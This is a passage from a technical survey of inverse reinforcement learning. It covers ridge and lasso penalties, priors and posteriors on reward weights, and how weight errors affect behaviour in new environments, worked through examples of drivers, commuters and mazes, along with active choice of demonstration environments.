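Yu and Ni's matrix also contains noise, but they prove that their estimate is consistent. They average neighbouring readings before forming the equations, and they take the limit in which sampling becomes so dense that the averaged noise vanishes. Recording more movements at the same coarse sampling rate would not satisfy this condition.

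Their simulations use a version of the method with extra regularization. They compared three kinds of recording for a system with four state variables and two controls, with noise at about 3% of the typical signal. The table shows average errors over 30 trials. The last column is the squared mismatch, relative to the expert's movement, when a controller based on the fitted model runs on the true system.

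| Recordings | Error in A and B | Error in the weights | Movement mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 movements of 2 s | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.0007 |
| 8 movements of 0.2 s from smaller starting states | 1.94 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 12 movements of 2 s, weights fitted to the first ten samples only | 0.066 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

In the last row, the second stage still worked well, with an index of 1.87. The weights were poor because the third stage used less than a tenth of a second of each movement, and its index fell to 0.056. The indices therefore helped to locate the problem, but they did not predict the size of the error. For the 0.2-second movements, the third-stage index was 0.006, about ten times smaller, yet the weight error was almost the same. Like the condition number, the indices also depend on the choice of units.

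More data improved the weight estimates when the recordings were informative. In a simulation of two masses connected by springs, increasing the number of movements from 30 to 1,000 reduced the median weight error from 0.064 to 0.016.

### What recordings of people can show

In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (2011), Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues asked people to reach for a target that left them free to choose the exact end point. A combination of two costs, the absolute work of the torques and the squared joint accelerations, best reproduced the average movements. One cost term had a non-negligible weight but contributed less than 1% of the total cost.

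A cost that contributes little to the total can still have a large influence on the movement. When the braking driver stops from 10 m/s, time makes up about 60% of the total cost, acceleration 31% and jerk 10%. But the driver's choice of duration depends on how quickly each cost changes with duration. At the optimal duration of 4.0 seconds, braking for longer would reduce the acceleration cost at a rate of 7.8 per second and the jerk cost at 7.2 per second, so the two influence the choice almost equally. Without the jerk cost, the driver would brake for only 2.9 seconds. Setting a weight to zero and recomputing the optimal movement is therefore a better test of whether the weight matters than looking at its share of the total cost.

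A person's true weights are unknown, so human recordings alone cannot show how accurate the estimated weights are. As with driving, a close match to the recorded behaviour is weak evidence of accuracy, and so are consistent estimates across sessions, as the bicycle simulation shows. There may also be no single set of true weights. Bečanović and colleagues note that people's costs may change during a movement and between repetitions, and that researchers usually assume fixed costs because more flexible ones take so long to compute.

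A simulate-and-recover test can at least show whether a method recovers weights that are already known. The researcher chooses weights, computes the optimal movements for the same tasks as in the human study, and adds realistic measurement errors. The researcher then applies the same smoothing and fitting to these artificial recordings and compares the estimates with the chosen weights. Researchers have done this for walking with a simulated five-link body whose costs they knew.

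The test should include the weights fitted to the human data and quite different ones, since an estimate can be stable in one region and unstable in another. It should also include mistakes in the model, such as wrong limb masses or a missing cost. If the method fails on data from its own model, there is little reason to trust its estimates for people. Success is harder to interpret, because a person's movements may depend on costs that the simulation left out.

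## Ridge penalties and other ways to stabilize the weights

When the recordings barely constrain the weights, an analyst can stabilize the estimate by adding outside information. The most common way is to penalize large weights. Hoerl and Kennard proposed this for regression in 1970 and called it ridge regression. Ridge regression replaces the least-squares estimate (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy with (XᵀX + kI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where k is positive and I is the identity matrix. This adds k to every eigenvalue of XᵀX, so even the smallest one has a moderate inverse.

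For reward weights, the analyst minimizes

L(θ) + (κ/2)‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and κ is the strength of the penalty. For any positive κ there is exactly one best-fitting weight vector, even if some directions are unidentifiable. The commuter who refused 100 floods also gets a finite weight, although κ largely determines it: −2.1 at κ = 0.05 and −5.2 at κ = 0.001.

### Shrinkage, bias and variance

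At the minimum, the gradient of the loss and the gradient of the penalty cancel:

φ(π_θ̂) − φ̂ + κθ̂ = 0.

Let e = φ̂ − φ_E be the error in the recorded feature averages. If the curvature is constant near the true weights θ*, the modelled feature expectation is φ_E + H(θ̂ − θ*), and solving for the estimate gives

θ̂ ≈ (H + κI)⁻¹(Hθ* + e).

The matrices H and H + κI have the same eigenvectors, so each direction can be treated separately. Along an eigenvector with curvature h, let t be the component of the true weights and e_h the component of the error. The estimate is then

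(h/(h + κ))t + e_h/(h + κ).

The factor h/(h + κ) is close to 1 where h is much larger than κ and close to 0 where h is much smaller. Ridge therefore leaves strong directions almost alone and pulls weak ones towards zero. The bias is −κt/(h + κ). In a well-specified model with deterministic dynamics and a fixed start, e_h has variance βh/n, so the expected squared error is

(κ²t² + βh/n)/(h + κ)².

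### Ridge on two features correlated at 0.99

We can avoid minus signs by reversing both features in the acceleration and jerk example, so that they measure gentle acceleration and low jerk. The curvature matrix stays the same. Suppose a driver cares only about acceleration, with true weights of (1, 0), and there are again 100 demonstrations at a temperature of 1. With κ = 0.05, the results for the two directions are as follows.

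| Change in the weights | Curvature | Shrinkage factor | Squared bias | Variance | Variance without ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both up together | 1.99 | 0.98 | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| One up, the other down | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.347 | 0.028 | 1.0 |

The total squared error falls from about 1.0 to 0.38. Nearly all of the remaining error is bias, and the average estimate is (0.57, 0.40). Ridge has moved much of the acceleration weight to jerk, which this driver doesn't care about, because two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than 1 and 0 but predict almost the same behaviour. *The Penalty Imposed by Ablated Data Augmentation* (2020) notes that, in general, a squared penalty is smallest when two almost perfectly correlated features get equal credit.

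The benefit depends on the true weights.

| True weights | Average ridge estimate | Squared error without ridge | Squared error with ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5 | 0.77, 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| 1, 0 | 0.57, 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| 2, 0 | 1.14, 0.81 | 1.0 | 1.42 |

The first row is the driver from the earlier sections, whose true weights are fairly similar, and ridge helps a lot. In the last row it does worse than no penalty. Comparing the error formulas shows that ridge reduces the error in a direction when

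t² < (β/(nh))(1 + 2h/κ).

A small enough κ always satisfies this condition, so some penalty always reduces the total error. The best κ for a direction is β/(nt²), which is 0.02 for the second driver and 0.005 for the third. But calculating it requires knowing the true weights, which the analyst is trying to estimate.

All these figures use the quadratic approximation and assume the same curvature for all three drivers. The curvature actually changes with the weights, so the figures are only a guide to the size of the effect.

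Ridge also makes the estimates look more trustworthy than they are. For the driver with weights of 1 and 0.5, the jerk weight had the wrong sign in 24% of data sets without a penalty and almost never does with ridge. Yet jerk still appears to matter more than acceleration in 36% of data sets, with or without the penalty, because ridge multiplies the estimated difference between the two weights by 0.17, which shrinks it without changing its sign.

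### A prior on the weights

One can read the ridge penalty as a Gaussian prior, a bell-shaped distribution that expresses what the analyst believes about the weights before seeing any recordings. If each weight has a prior mean of zero and a variance of s², the negative logarithm of the prior is ‖θ‖²/(2s²) plus a constant. When the dynamics are deterministic, the n demonstrations add nL(θ)/β. Minimizing the sum gives the most probable weights, and multiplying it by β/n turns it into the ridge loss with

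κ = β/(ns²).

In the example, κ = 0.05 corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 0.45, so the analyst is in effect assuming that each weight probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9. A weight of 1 is slightly outside this range and a weight of 2 is far outside it, which is why ridge fails for the third driver.

The formula also shows that κ should shrink as demonstrations accumulate. If the analyst keeps κ at 0.05, the estimate for the second driver stays at (0.57, 0.40) even with unlimited data. With a fixed prior and 5,000 demonstrations, κ falls to 0.001 and the average estimate becomes (0.95, 0.05). But two drivers with identical preferences can then appear to differ just because one has more recordings.

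### Approximate feature matching

The condition at the minimum can also be written as

φ̂ − φ(π_θ̂) = κθ̂.

The ridge penalty therefore replaces exact feature matching with a mismatch proportional to the weights. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, explain why allowing a mismatch is useful. They estimate where bird species live from recorded sightings, often a hundred or fewer per species. Feature averages in such a sample almost never equal the true expectations, so requiring an exact match would rule out even the true distribution.

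They therefore replace the requirement with a cost for missing it. For trajectories with deterministic dynamics and β = 1, their method chooses the distribution that minimizes

−entropy + ‖φ̂ − E[φ(τ)]‖²/(2κ).

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best distribution is again a softmax, and that its weights are the mismatch divided by κ. This is the ridge solution. A small κ penalizes any mismatch heavily, and as κ approaches zero the method reduces to exact matching.

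In the example with true weights of (1, 0), the remaining mismatch averages 0.029 for acceleration and 0.020 for jerk. The recorded averages have standard errors of 0.10, so both mismatches are well within the sampling noise, even though the ridge penalty changes the weights drastically.

### Standardizing the features first

The penalty is a sum of squared weights, so it depends on the features' units. Recording a distance in kilometres instead of metres makes its penalty a million times larger. Analysts therefore usually divide each feature by its standard deviation before applying ridge. Under the resulting prior, a typical change in one feature matters about as much to the driver as a typical change in another. This is also an assumption, but it is often more reasonable than one that depends on the choice of units.

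The flooded road has a true weight of −5. With κ = 0.05 and unlimited data, ridge gives −2.1 if the analyst leaves the feature unscaled, and −4.8 if the analyst standardizes it and then converts the weight back. The quadratic approximation gives −0.6 for the unscaled feature. It exaggerates the shrinkage because the curvature rises as the weight moves towards zero.

Huang and colleagues divide each feature by its largest value in the data set, as does *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*. This also removes the units, but a single extreme event can then set the scale. If one emergency stop has ten times the jerk of any other manoeuvre, all other jerk values fall between 0 and 0.1. The weight on jerk then has to be ten times larger to explain the same choices, which makes its penalty a hundred times larger.

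### Choosing κ by held-out likelihood

The usual way to choose κ is to fit the weights on part of the demonstrations at several values of κ and keep the value that gives the remaining demonstrations the highest likelihood. The expected loss in held-out log-likelihood is roughly half the curvature-weighted error divided by β, so errors in weak directions barely affect the choice.

Suppose we also record twenty other features that the driver with weights of (2, 0) doesn't care about. Each has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with everything else. A larger κ reduces the noise in these twenty weights, which improves prediction more than the bias in the acceleration and jerk weights harms it.

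| κ | Expected held-out loss per drive, above the minimum | Total squared weight error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.110 | 1.2 |
| 0.005 (best for the weights) | 0.107 | 0.87 |
| 0.16 (best for prediction) | 0.098 | 1.9 |

Even with unlimited held-out data, an analyst using this method would choose the last row. The average estimates for acceleration and jerk would be 0.98 and 0.87, and the total weight error would be larger than without a penalty.

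With a realistic amount of held-out data, the choice of κ is also noisy. For the same driver without the extra features, raising κ from 0 to 0.05 increases the total weight error by about 40% but lowers the expected log-likelihood per drive by only 0.003. The difference between the two fits varies from drive to drive with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the average difference would reach two standard errors only after around 10,000 held-out drives.

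### Penalties in published methods

Huang and colleagues subtract λ‖θ‖² from the log-likelihood of each driver's demonstrations to prevent overfitting. They chose λ = 0.01 over 0.1 and 0.001 by comparing the average likelihood of demonstrations from ten drivers. This value corresponds to a weak prior on each weight, with a standard deviation of about 7. With 35 training demonstrations per driver and features between 0 and 1, the penalty halves the estimate only along directions in which the features vary by about 2% of their range. Near-collinear pairs such as acceleration and jerk may well produce such directions.

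They then interpret the weights as preferences, for example describing one driver as mainly concerned with comfort. The penalty doesn't make the comparison between acceleration and jerk more reliable, so conclusions about comfort as a whole are safer. They also fix the weight on collisions at −10 instead of estimating it, in effect giving it a prior with zero variance, because this improved the model's accuracy.

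Huang and colleagues chose the number of training steps in the same search, and this number can act as a second penalty. Gradient descent from zero moves quickly along strong directions and slowly along weak ones. In the two-feature example, 36 steps of size 0.5 take the weak component only 17% of the way to its unpenalized value, about the same as ridge with κ = 0.05. The exact equivalence doesn't apply to their more elaborate optimizer, but an analyst who reports κ without the stopping rule may be leaving out part of the regularization.

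In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) recover reward weights by least squares. They observe an agent that is still learning and assume that it improves its policy by following the gradient of its expected reward. Each change in the policy's parameters is then a known matrix times the unknown reward weights, plus error. These changes serve as the response variable y in the regression, which ordinary demonstrations lack. The bound on the weight error grows as the smallest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix shrinks, so they suggest a squared penalty when the matrix is nearly singular. They also note that errors in the estimated gradients cause a bias that remains even with more observed learning steps. This is the errors-in-variables problem from the movement studies, and ridge does not correct it.

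Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, report one of the few tests that compare results with and without a penalty. They use an elastic net penalty, which penalizes both the absolute and the squared size of each change to the weights. Since the penalty applies to the changes, it does not pull the final weights towards zero, and those weights can depend on where the search starts and stops. The test used a simulated point mass that had to reach a target among four obstacles.

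| Version of the method | Behaviour from different starting points |
|---|---|
| No additions | Failed completely |
| Also fitted to shortened trajectories | Some runs reached the target |
| Shortened trajectories and the penalty | Better, but with some collisions |
| Shortened trajectories and a check that each step improves the movement | All runs reached the target, but several hit obstacles |
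| All three additions | Best results |

The penalty helped the search find a useful cost function. But Mehrdad and colleagues judged these versions by the resulting movements, so the test does not show whether the penalty made the weights more accurate. For a simulated robot arm with 37 features, they dropped the penalty and limited every weight to between 0 and 1.

### Lasso, merging and dropping features

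The lasso replaces the squared penalty with κ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and it often sets some weights to exactly zero. In Dudík and colleagues' framework, this penalty corresponds to letting each modelled average differ from the recorded average by up to a fixed amount. A feature gets a weight of zero if the other features already bring its modelled average within that amount.

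If two features are near-duplicates, small errors in the recorded averages can determine which one the lasso keeps. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same sum of absolute values, so the lasso penalizes them equally. Suppose a driver gives acceleration and jerk equal weights of 0.5. With κ = 0.05 and 100 demonstrations, the lasso drops acceleration in 25% of data sets, drops jerk in another 25% and keeps both in the rest. An analyst with only one data set might conclude that the driver ignores one of the two features.

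The analyst can also simplify the model before fitting it. Merging acceleration and jerk into one feature forces their weights to be equal, and dropping one sets its weight to zero. The next table gives the total squared error for the same three drivers.

| True weights | No change | Ridge, κ = 0.05 | Merge | Drop jerk | Drop acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 2.0 |
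| 1, 0 | 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| 2, 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 7.9 |

Dropping jerk works almost perfectly for drivers who don't care about it, but dropping acceleration works very badly for all three. The recordings give little help in choosing between these options. Merging has an advantage the table doesn't show, because the data determine the sum of the two weights well. If the analyst reports only a single weight for harsh driving and makes no claim about its parts, the report no longer contains the bias.

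Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, automate the choice of features. Their candidates are the state variables, their squares and their products. They estimate each recorded trajectory's probability from how often its states occur in the data, then rank the features by how well each one alone predicts the logarithm of that probability. They use the highest-ranked features in an ordinary maximum entropy fit.

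In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, a policy trained on the selected features scored 455 out of 500, compared with 115 for one trained on all the candidate features. In two other tasks, the selected features did about as well as the full set. Baimukashev and colleagues compared only the policies and not the weights. Ranking features one at a time does not remove near-duplicates. If acceleration's correlation with the log-probability is 0.80, and jerk is related to the log-probability only through acceleration, jerk's correlation is 0.79. With 100 trajectories, the F-statistics used to rank the two features are about 174 and 165, so the method would probably keep both or neither.

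*Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (2023) instead compares whole sets of features, weighing each set's fit against a bound on its complexity. This can account for overlap between features, since adding a near-duplicate improves the fit very little. But the method still selects for prediction, so two sets that differ only in which near-duplicate they contain would score almost the same.

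### Projecting out unidentifiable directions

Ridge looks like an easier remedy for directions with exactly zero curvature than the projection that Villin and colleagues use, because the shrinkage factor is zero when h is zero. With deterministic dynamics and a fixed start, the two methods agree as κ becomes small.

When transitions are random, a small ridge penalty can be much worse than projection. With the ridge penalty, a chance shift of e_h in the recorded averages becomes a weight of e_h/κ, whereas projection removes the shift before fitting. For example, if the shift is 0.01 and κ is 0.001, the ridge estimate contains a spurious component of 10.

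Weak directions, however, affect behaviour, and the driver may have real preferences along them, so removing these directions could discard those preferences. In the two-feature example, projecting out the weak direction gives the same result as merging acceleration and jerk.

### Pooling several people or tasks

Recordings of other people can supply some of the missing information. If 50 drivers share the same weights and each provides 100 demonstrations, the pooled data are enough to estimate the acceleration and jerk weights with a standard error of 0.10. If their weights differ, the pooled estimate is a compromise that may not fit any of them. Huang and colleagues compared individual reward functions with a single one fitted to 20 vehicles. On held-out scenes, the smallest error in final position among the three most likely trajectories averaged 2.07 metres with individual weights and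 2.68 metres with common ones.

An intermediate option is to shrink each driver's weights towards the group average, θ₀. The penalty becomes (κ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², and the bias depends on the distance between θ* and θ₀. For the driver with weights (2, 0), centring the penalty on (1.5, 0) reduces the total squared error from 1.4 to 0.12, while centring it on (0, 1.5) raises the error to 4.3.

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) pools data from people who have different rewards in the same environment. It assumes that a few shared patterns, mixed in different proportions, can describe everyone's choice probabilities. Data from people who visit some part of the environment can then inform the estimates for a person who never does. The method fits the patterns and proportions with squared penalties on both, then computes a reward from each pattern and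 combines the results. With 128 tasks, it was up to 13 times faster than a method that handled each task separately.

Besides the shared patterns, the guarantees require that everyone faces the same transition probabilities, that the analyst knows a weighted average of the rewards in each state (for instance, that doing nothing is worth zero), and that the people who visit each state differ enough to distinguish the patterns. Tran and colleagues describe the shared patterns as an approximation that does not follow from linear rewards, although one can test it on observed choices.

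Their method addresses missing coverage, not near-collinear features. It recovers a reward for each state and action without hand-chosen features, so it does not estimate weights on acceleration and jerk.

### Reporting a posterior instead of a point

Ridge gives the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior, but it says nothing about how probable other weights are. The full posterior, which combines the prior with the recordings, has approximate covariance

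(β/n)(H + κI)⁻¹.

For the driver with weights of (1, 0), the ridge estimate of the jerk weight averages 0.40 across data sets, with a standard deviation of 0.13. An analyst who used 0.13 as the standard error would place the jerk weight about three standard errors above zero, although the true weight is zero. Resampling the demonstrations is misleading in the same way, because it measures the variance of the ridge estimate but not its bias. The posterior standard deviation is 0.29, so a typical 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.0 and includes the true value.

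A poor prior makes the posterior unreliable. For the driver with true weights of (2, 0), the typical posterior interval is 0.2 to 1.4 for jerk and 0.6 to 1.7 for acceleration, and neither contains the true weight.

The ratio of the posterior standard deviation to the prior standard deviation in each direction shows how much the recordings reduced the uncertainty. This ratio is √(κ/(h + κ)). For κ = 0.05, it is 0.16 along the strong direction, so the recordings removed most of the uncertainty there. It is 0.91 along the weak direction, so the posterior's division of weight between acceleration and jerk comes almost entirely from the prior.

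In *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, Koev (2026) considers Bayesian methods infeasible in practice for continuous environments, because they have to sample many reward functions and solve a planning problem for each. This is a serious obstacle for a large simulator, but Huang and colleagues, for example, avoid repeated planning by approximating each driver's options with a fixed set of candidate trajectories and storing their features. Testing new weights then takes only a softmax over the stored candidates. When even that is too slow, the covariance formula above needs only the curvature at the fitted weights.

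### An assumption in place of evidence

The main objection to all these remedies is that they replace missing evidence with an assumption. For the driver with weights of (1, 0), ridge estimates a jerk weight of about 0.40, but nothing the driver did supports that value over zero.

A defender of ridge can reply that leaving out the penalty is also an assumption, equivalent to a prior under which a weight of a million is as plausible as a weight of 1. Few analysts believe that. Even a rough prior can rule out absurd estimates, and the ridge penalty reduced the error considerably in two of the three examples above. With ridge, the assumption is also an explicit number, whereas an analyst may drop a feature without mentioning it.

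This reply is convincing when the prior comes from real knowledge, such as the weights of similar drivers, or when the goal is to predict behaviour in the same environment. It is weaker when the analyst chooses κ for numerical stability or by held-out likelihood and then interprets the individual weights, because neither method provides information about how a driver weighs acceleration against jerk. A penalty can also remove a preference that the demonstrations show. In a grid-world test in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024), a penalty that favoured smooth rewards gave a simpler result but missed the experts' shared tendency to move right, towards the goal.

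In some applications, the designer uses the penalty to impose the assumption deliberately. Koev trains simulated cars on recordings that mix considerate and aggressive drivers, and uses a squared penalty to pull the learned reward towards a level of consideration that the designer has chosen. The objection does not apply here, because the designer wants a car that behaves well, not an estimate of what the recorded drivers preferred.

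## Weight errors in new environments and demonstrations that reduce them

Badly wrong weights can predict a driver's behaviour on familiar roads almost perfectly. The errors matter when someone uses the weights in a new environment, for example to program a car for roads the driver never took. How much they matter depends on the new environment's curvature matrix, which also shows how much a few demonstrations there would improve the weights.

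### The loss from acting on wrong weights

Let J*_P(θ) be the best attainable value of expected reward plus entropy bonus in environment P. Someone who estimates the weights as θ̂ will use the policy that is optimal for θ̂. That policy has a fixed feature expectation and a fixed entropy in P, so the value it earns is a linear function of the true weights. This function equals J*_P at θ̂ and never rises above it, so it is the tangent to J*_P at θ̂. The loss is the gap between the curve and the tangent at the true weights θ*. For small errors, this is

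½(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀH_P(θ̂ − θ*),

where H_P is the curvature matrix of P. Villin and colleagues also give an exact version, which averages the curvature along the line from θ̂ to θ*. If the error has length at most β/B, where B again bounds the length of Z(τ), the factor of ½ becomes a number between 0.26 and 1.

In the acceleration and jerk example, the expected loss on the roads where the analyst recorded the driver is βd/(2n), or 0.01 after 100 drives. Now suppose someone uses the weights on a long descent, where a driver can brake either once, long and firmly, or many times, briefly and lightly. Firm braking has more acceleration and less jerk, so the two features have a correlation of −0.99, though their standard deviations are still 1. The strong and weak directions have swapped, so the division of weight between acceleration and jerk, which hardly affected behaviour on the usual roads, now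 largely determines it.

| Estimated weights (true: −1, −0.5) | Loss on the usual roads | Loss on the descent |
|---|---|---|
| −0.95, −0.45 | 0.005 | Below 0.0001 |
| −0.29, −1.21 | 0.005 | 1.0 |
| Average over data sets of 100 drives | 0.01 | 1.0 |

A loss of 1.0 is as bad for this driver as one extra standard deviation of acceleration on every drive. These figures use the quadratic approximation, which is exact if the feature returns follow a normal distribution and otherwise gives only a rough size for the effect. The ridge penalty from the previous section would reduce the loss on the descent to about 0.11 for this driver, but for the driver who cares only about acceleration, with a weight of 2, it would raise the loss to 1.4.

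In the lorry driver example with 50 recordings, an error of one standard error in the weak direction gave weights of 2.59, −0.91 and 2.14 instead of 2, −1 and 1, but the behaviour hardly changed. Suppose the driver can now swerve into an emptier lane, which adds 1 unit of speed, 4 units of jerk and 1 unit of distance. The real driver would swerve 27% of the time, but a driver with the estimated weights would swerve 75% of the time. The loss is 0.50 per choice, compared with 0.01 in the original situation.

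The quadratic formula can be far off when errors are large. As an example, the next table uses the commuter whose flood weight is −5 and assumes that this commuter values each minute saved at 1. It gives the exact loss per choice for two wrong estimates.

| Estimated flood weight | Roads otherwise identical | Flooded road 10 minutes faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 0.006 |
| −15 | 0.007 | 4.9 |

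The quadratic formula, with the curvature taken at the true weight, gives only 0.08 for the top left entry. Underestimating the dislike of floods loses a lot of reward when a dry road is just as fast, while overestimating it loses almost none unless the dry road is a long detour. An analyst who knows where the weights will be used can therefore often tell which error to worry about.

### Ten drives somewhere else

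The first 100 drives provide a total curvature of 1 in the weak direction. If the driver has the same weights and temperature everywhere, each drive on the descent adds 1.99 to it.

| Drives added to the first 100 | Standard error in the weak direction | Expected loss, usual roads | Expected loss, descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| 10 on the usual roads | 0.95 | 0.009 | 0.90 |
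| 10 on the descent | 0.22 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

Ten drives on the descent reduce the standard error of each weight from 0.71 to 0.16. The analyst would need 1,990 more drives on the usual roads to learn as much about the weak direction.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

The choice is obvious with only two environments, but Villin and colleagues consider an analyst who has many. In each round, the analyst picks one environment, records m demonstrations in it and refits the weights to all the data so far. The aim is to minimize the largest loss across the available environments.

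Let H_k be the sum of the curvature matrices of the environments chosen in the first k rounds. Once there is enough information in every identifiable direction, with probability at least 1 − δ the true weights lie in the confidence ellipsoid

(θ̂_k − θ*)ᵀH_k(θ̂_k − θ*) ≤ ρ², where ρ² ≈ 40 d* log(3d*km/(βδ))/m.

Here d* is the multi-environment version of the earlier effective dimension. The result extends Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound for a fixed environment to environments that the analyst chooses in response to earlier demonstrations. The ellipsoid is narrower in directions with more accumulated information.

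To decide where to go next, the analyst compares each environment P with the information collected so far. The information gain is the largest value of

vᵀH_P v / vᵀH_k v

over all identifiable directions v. It is large if P depends strongly on a direction about which the analyst knows little. The gain multiplied by ρ² is also an upper bound on the loss in P, so the environment with the largest gain is the one where the current weights might do worst. After 100 drives on the usual roads, the gain is 0.01 for those roads and 1.99 for the descent. The rule would choose the descent for the next 100 drives and then alternate between the two.

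The gain depends on the true weights, so a gain computed from a poor early estimate could be misleading. Villin and colleagues therefore begin with a round-robin warm-up, in which the analyst takes the environments in turn. The warm-up ends when the information in the least-informed direction reaches 2(B/β)²ρ². The estimated curvatures are then within a factor of e of the true ones. This threshold is very cautious. In the two-environment example with B = 6, a budget of 200,000 drives and 95% confidence, the warm-up would take about 98,000 drives, although ten drives on the descent remove most of the loss.

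After the warm-up, the worst loss over the available environments falls as

d*d/(nm),

up to constants and logarithms, where n is now the number of rounds and d the number of identifiable directions. This holds if the warm-up takes at most half the rounds and m is not too large. The proof tracks the determinant of H_k. Each choice of an environment with a large gain multiplies the determinant by a large factor. But the information in each of the d directions can grow only in proportion to k, so the logarithm of the determinant grows by at most about d log k. The gains therefore have to shrink roughly as d/k.

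The number of environments affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. If round-robin continues throughout, the same analysis guarantees only a rate of d* times the number of environments, divided by nm, because most environments may add nothing new.

### Directions that no available environment reveals

When a new environment depends on features that none of the available environments reveal, Villin and colleagues' bound has a second term. This term is proportional to W² times the new environment's largest curvature along the unrevealed directions, where W is the assumed limit on the length of the weight vector. More demonstrations from the available environments do not reduce it. For example, recordings from a dry summer in a hundred cities leave the flood weight unknown. If the fit leaves that weight at zero and the true weight is −5, the loss is 1.8 for every choice between a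 flooded road and an equally fast dry one. The only remedies are to add an environment with floods or to use outside knowledge.

### The link to experimental design

In regression, a D-optimal design chooses measurements that maximize the determinant of XᵀX, which minimizes the volume of the confidence ellipsoid for the coefficients. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest variance of the predicted outcome over all the points one could measure. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two criteria have the same solution when the design can divide measurements among the points in any proportions.

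A regression measurement with features x adds xxᵀ to the information matrix M. The variance of the prediction at x is proportional to xᵀM⁻¹x, and adding the measurement multiplies the determinant of M by 1 + xᵀM⁻¹x. Choosing the point with the most uncertain prediction therefore increases the determinant the most. The information gain in Villin and colleagues' rule corresponds to xᵀM⁻¹x. They note that their rule would be exactly this greedy D-optimal method if each H_P had the form xxᵀ and did not depend on the weights.

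In general, a demonstration provides information about several directions at once. The theorem also covers rules that use the sum of the gains over all directions or the increase in the logarithm of the determinant, which is the rule used in the experiments below. In the two-environment example, dividing the drives equally between the usual roads and the descent reduces the area of the confidence ellipse to a seventh of what it would be with all the drives on the usual roads.

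The analyst can also plan all the demonstrations in advance by computing every curvature matrix at zero weights. This is useful when the expert is available only once, but the plan can't be adjusted for what the early demonstrations show about which choices are close.

### Environments where the current estimate would fail

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes an earlier method that chooses environments using a probability distribution over reward functions. For each environment, the method finds the policy with the smallest expected loss under this distribution. The expert then gives a demonstration in the environment where that smallest expected loss is largest.

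The paper's example is a maze with three goals and patches of lava. The expert always walks to the nearest goal, so any number of demonstrations in one maze would show only that goal. After the first demonstration, the method chooses different mazes for the later ones, and within three rounds it locates all three goals and most of the lava.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prefer expected loss to a measure of uncertainty because it avoids using demonstrations to learn parts of the reward that never affect a decision. That is sensible if the goal is good behaviour, but less so if the analyst wants to interpret the weights. If the only available environments resemble the usual roads, the expected loss is already 0.01 after 100 drives, which leaves the method little to reduce, although each weight still has a standard error of 0.71.

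### Tests on random problems and mazes

Villin and colleagues compared these methods on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each training set contained ten environments, which either differed from each other to a similar degree or included some that were much more unusual than the rest. Each method observed 100 demonstrations, one per round. They then computed the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. The table gives losses multiplied by 100, averaged over 20 runs.

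| Method | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Round-robin for a third of the rounds, then information gain | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Imitating the expert from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Estimating the reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

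In the evenly diverse sets, active choice selected the environments about equally often and had little advantage over round-robin. In the unevenly diverse sets, it concentrated on the most isolated environment and on several that had much in common with the others, and its loss was about a third lower than round-robin's. Estimating a reward from a single environment did worse than imitating the expert, although a reward function is supposed to transfer better than a copied policy. Estimated rewards transferred better only when the demonstrations came from several environments.

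The loss also depended on the criterion. In the unevenly diverse sets, it was 12.40 using the sum of the gains and 15.23 using only the largest gain. Planning everything in advance gave losses between 12.64 and 15.14.

The second test used sets of 100 mazes, each with 49 cells and three goals of different value. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that round-robin reached with 100. With a warm-up, it caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Planning in advance did worse than round-robin, so its good results on the random problems may not be typical.

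Walls cut off every goal in about a third of the mazes, and the active rule often chose these mazes. When a goal is reachable, a consistent expert walks straight to it, and the route reveals little about the other cells. When no goal is reachable and the maze is otherwise open, the expert wanders at random, which indicates that the reachable cells are equally good, since any preference would show in its path. As in the commuter example, choices between nearly equal options are the informative ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues' criterion would tend to avoid such mazes, since every policy does about equally well in them.

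All these problems were small enough to solve exactly, and every combination of state and action had its own feature. The tests therefore did not cover a small set of hand-chosen features that rise and fall together. For acceleration and jerk, only the theory and calculations like the one above support active choice. The warm-up did not help in any of the tests, although it may protect against a bad start in other problems. The method also needs an optimal policy for every environment, which takes a lot of computation in a realistic driving simulator.

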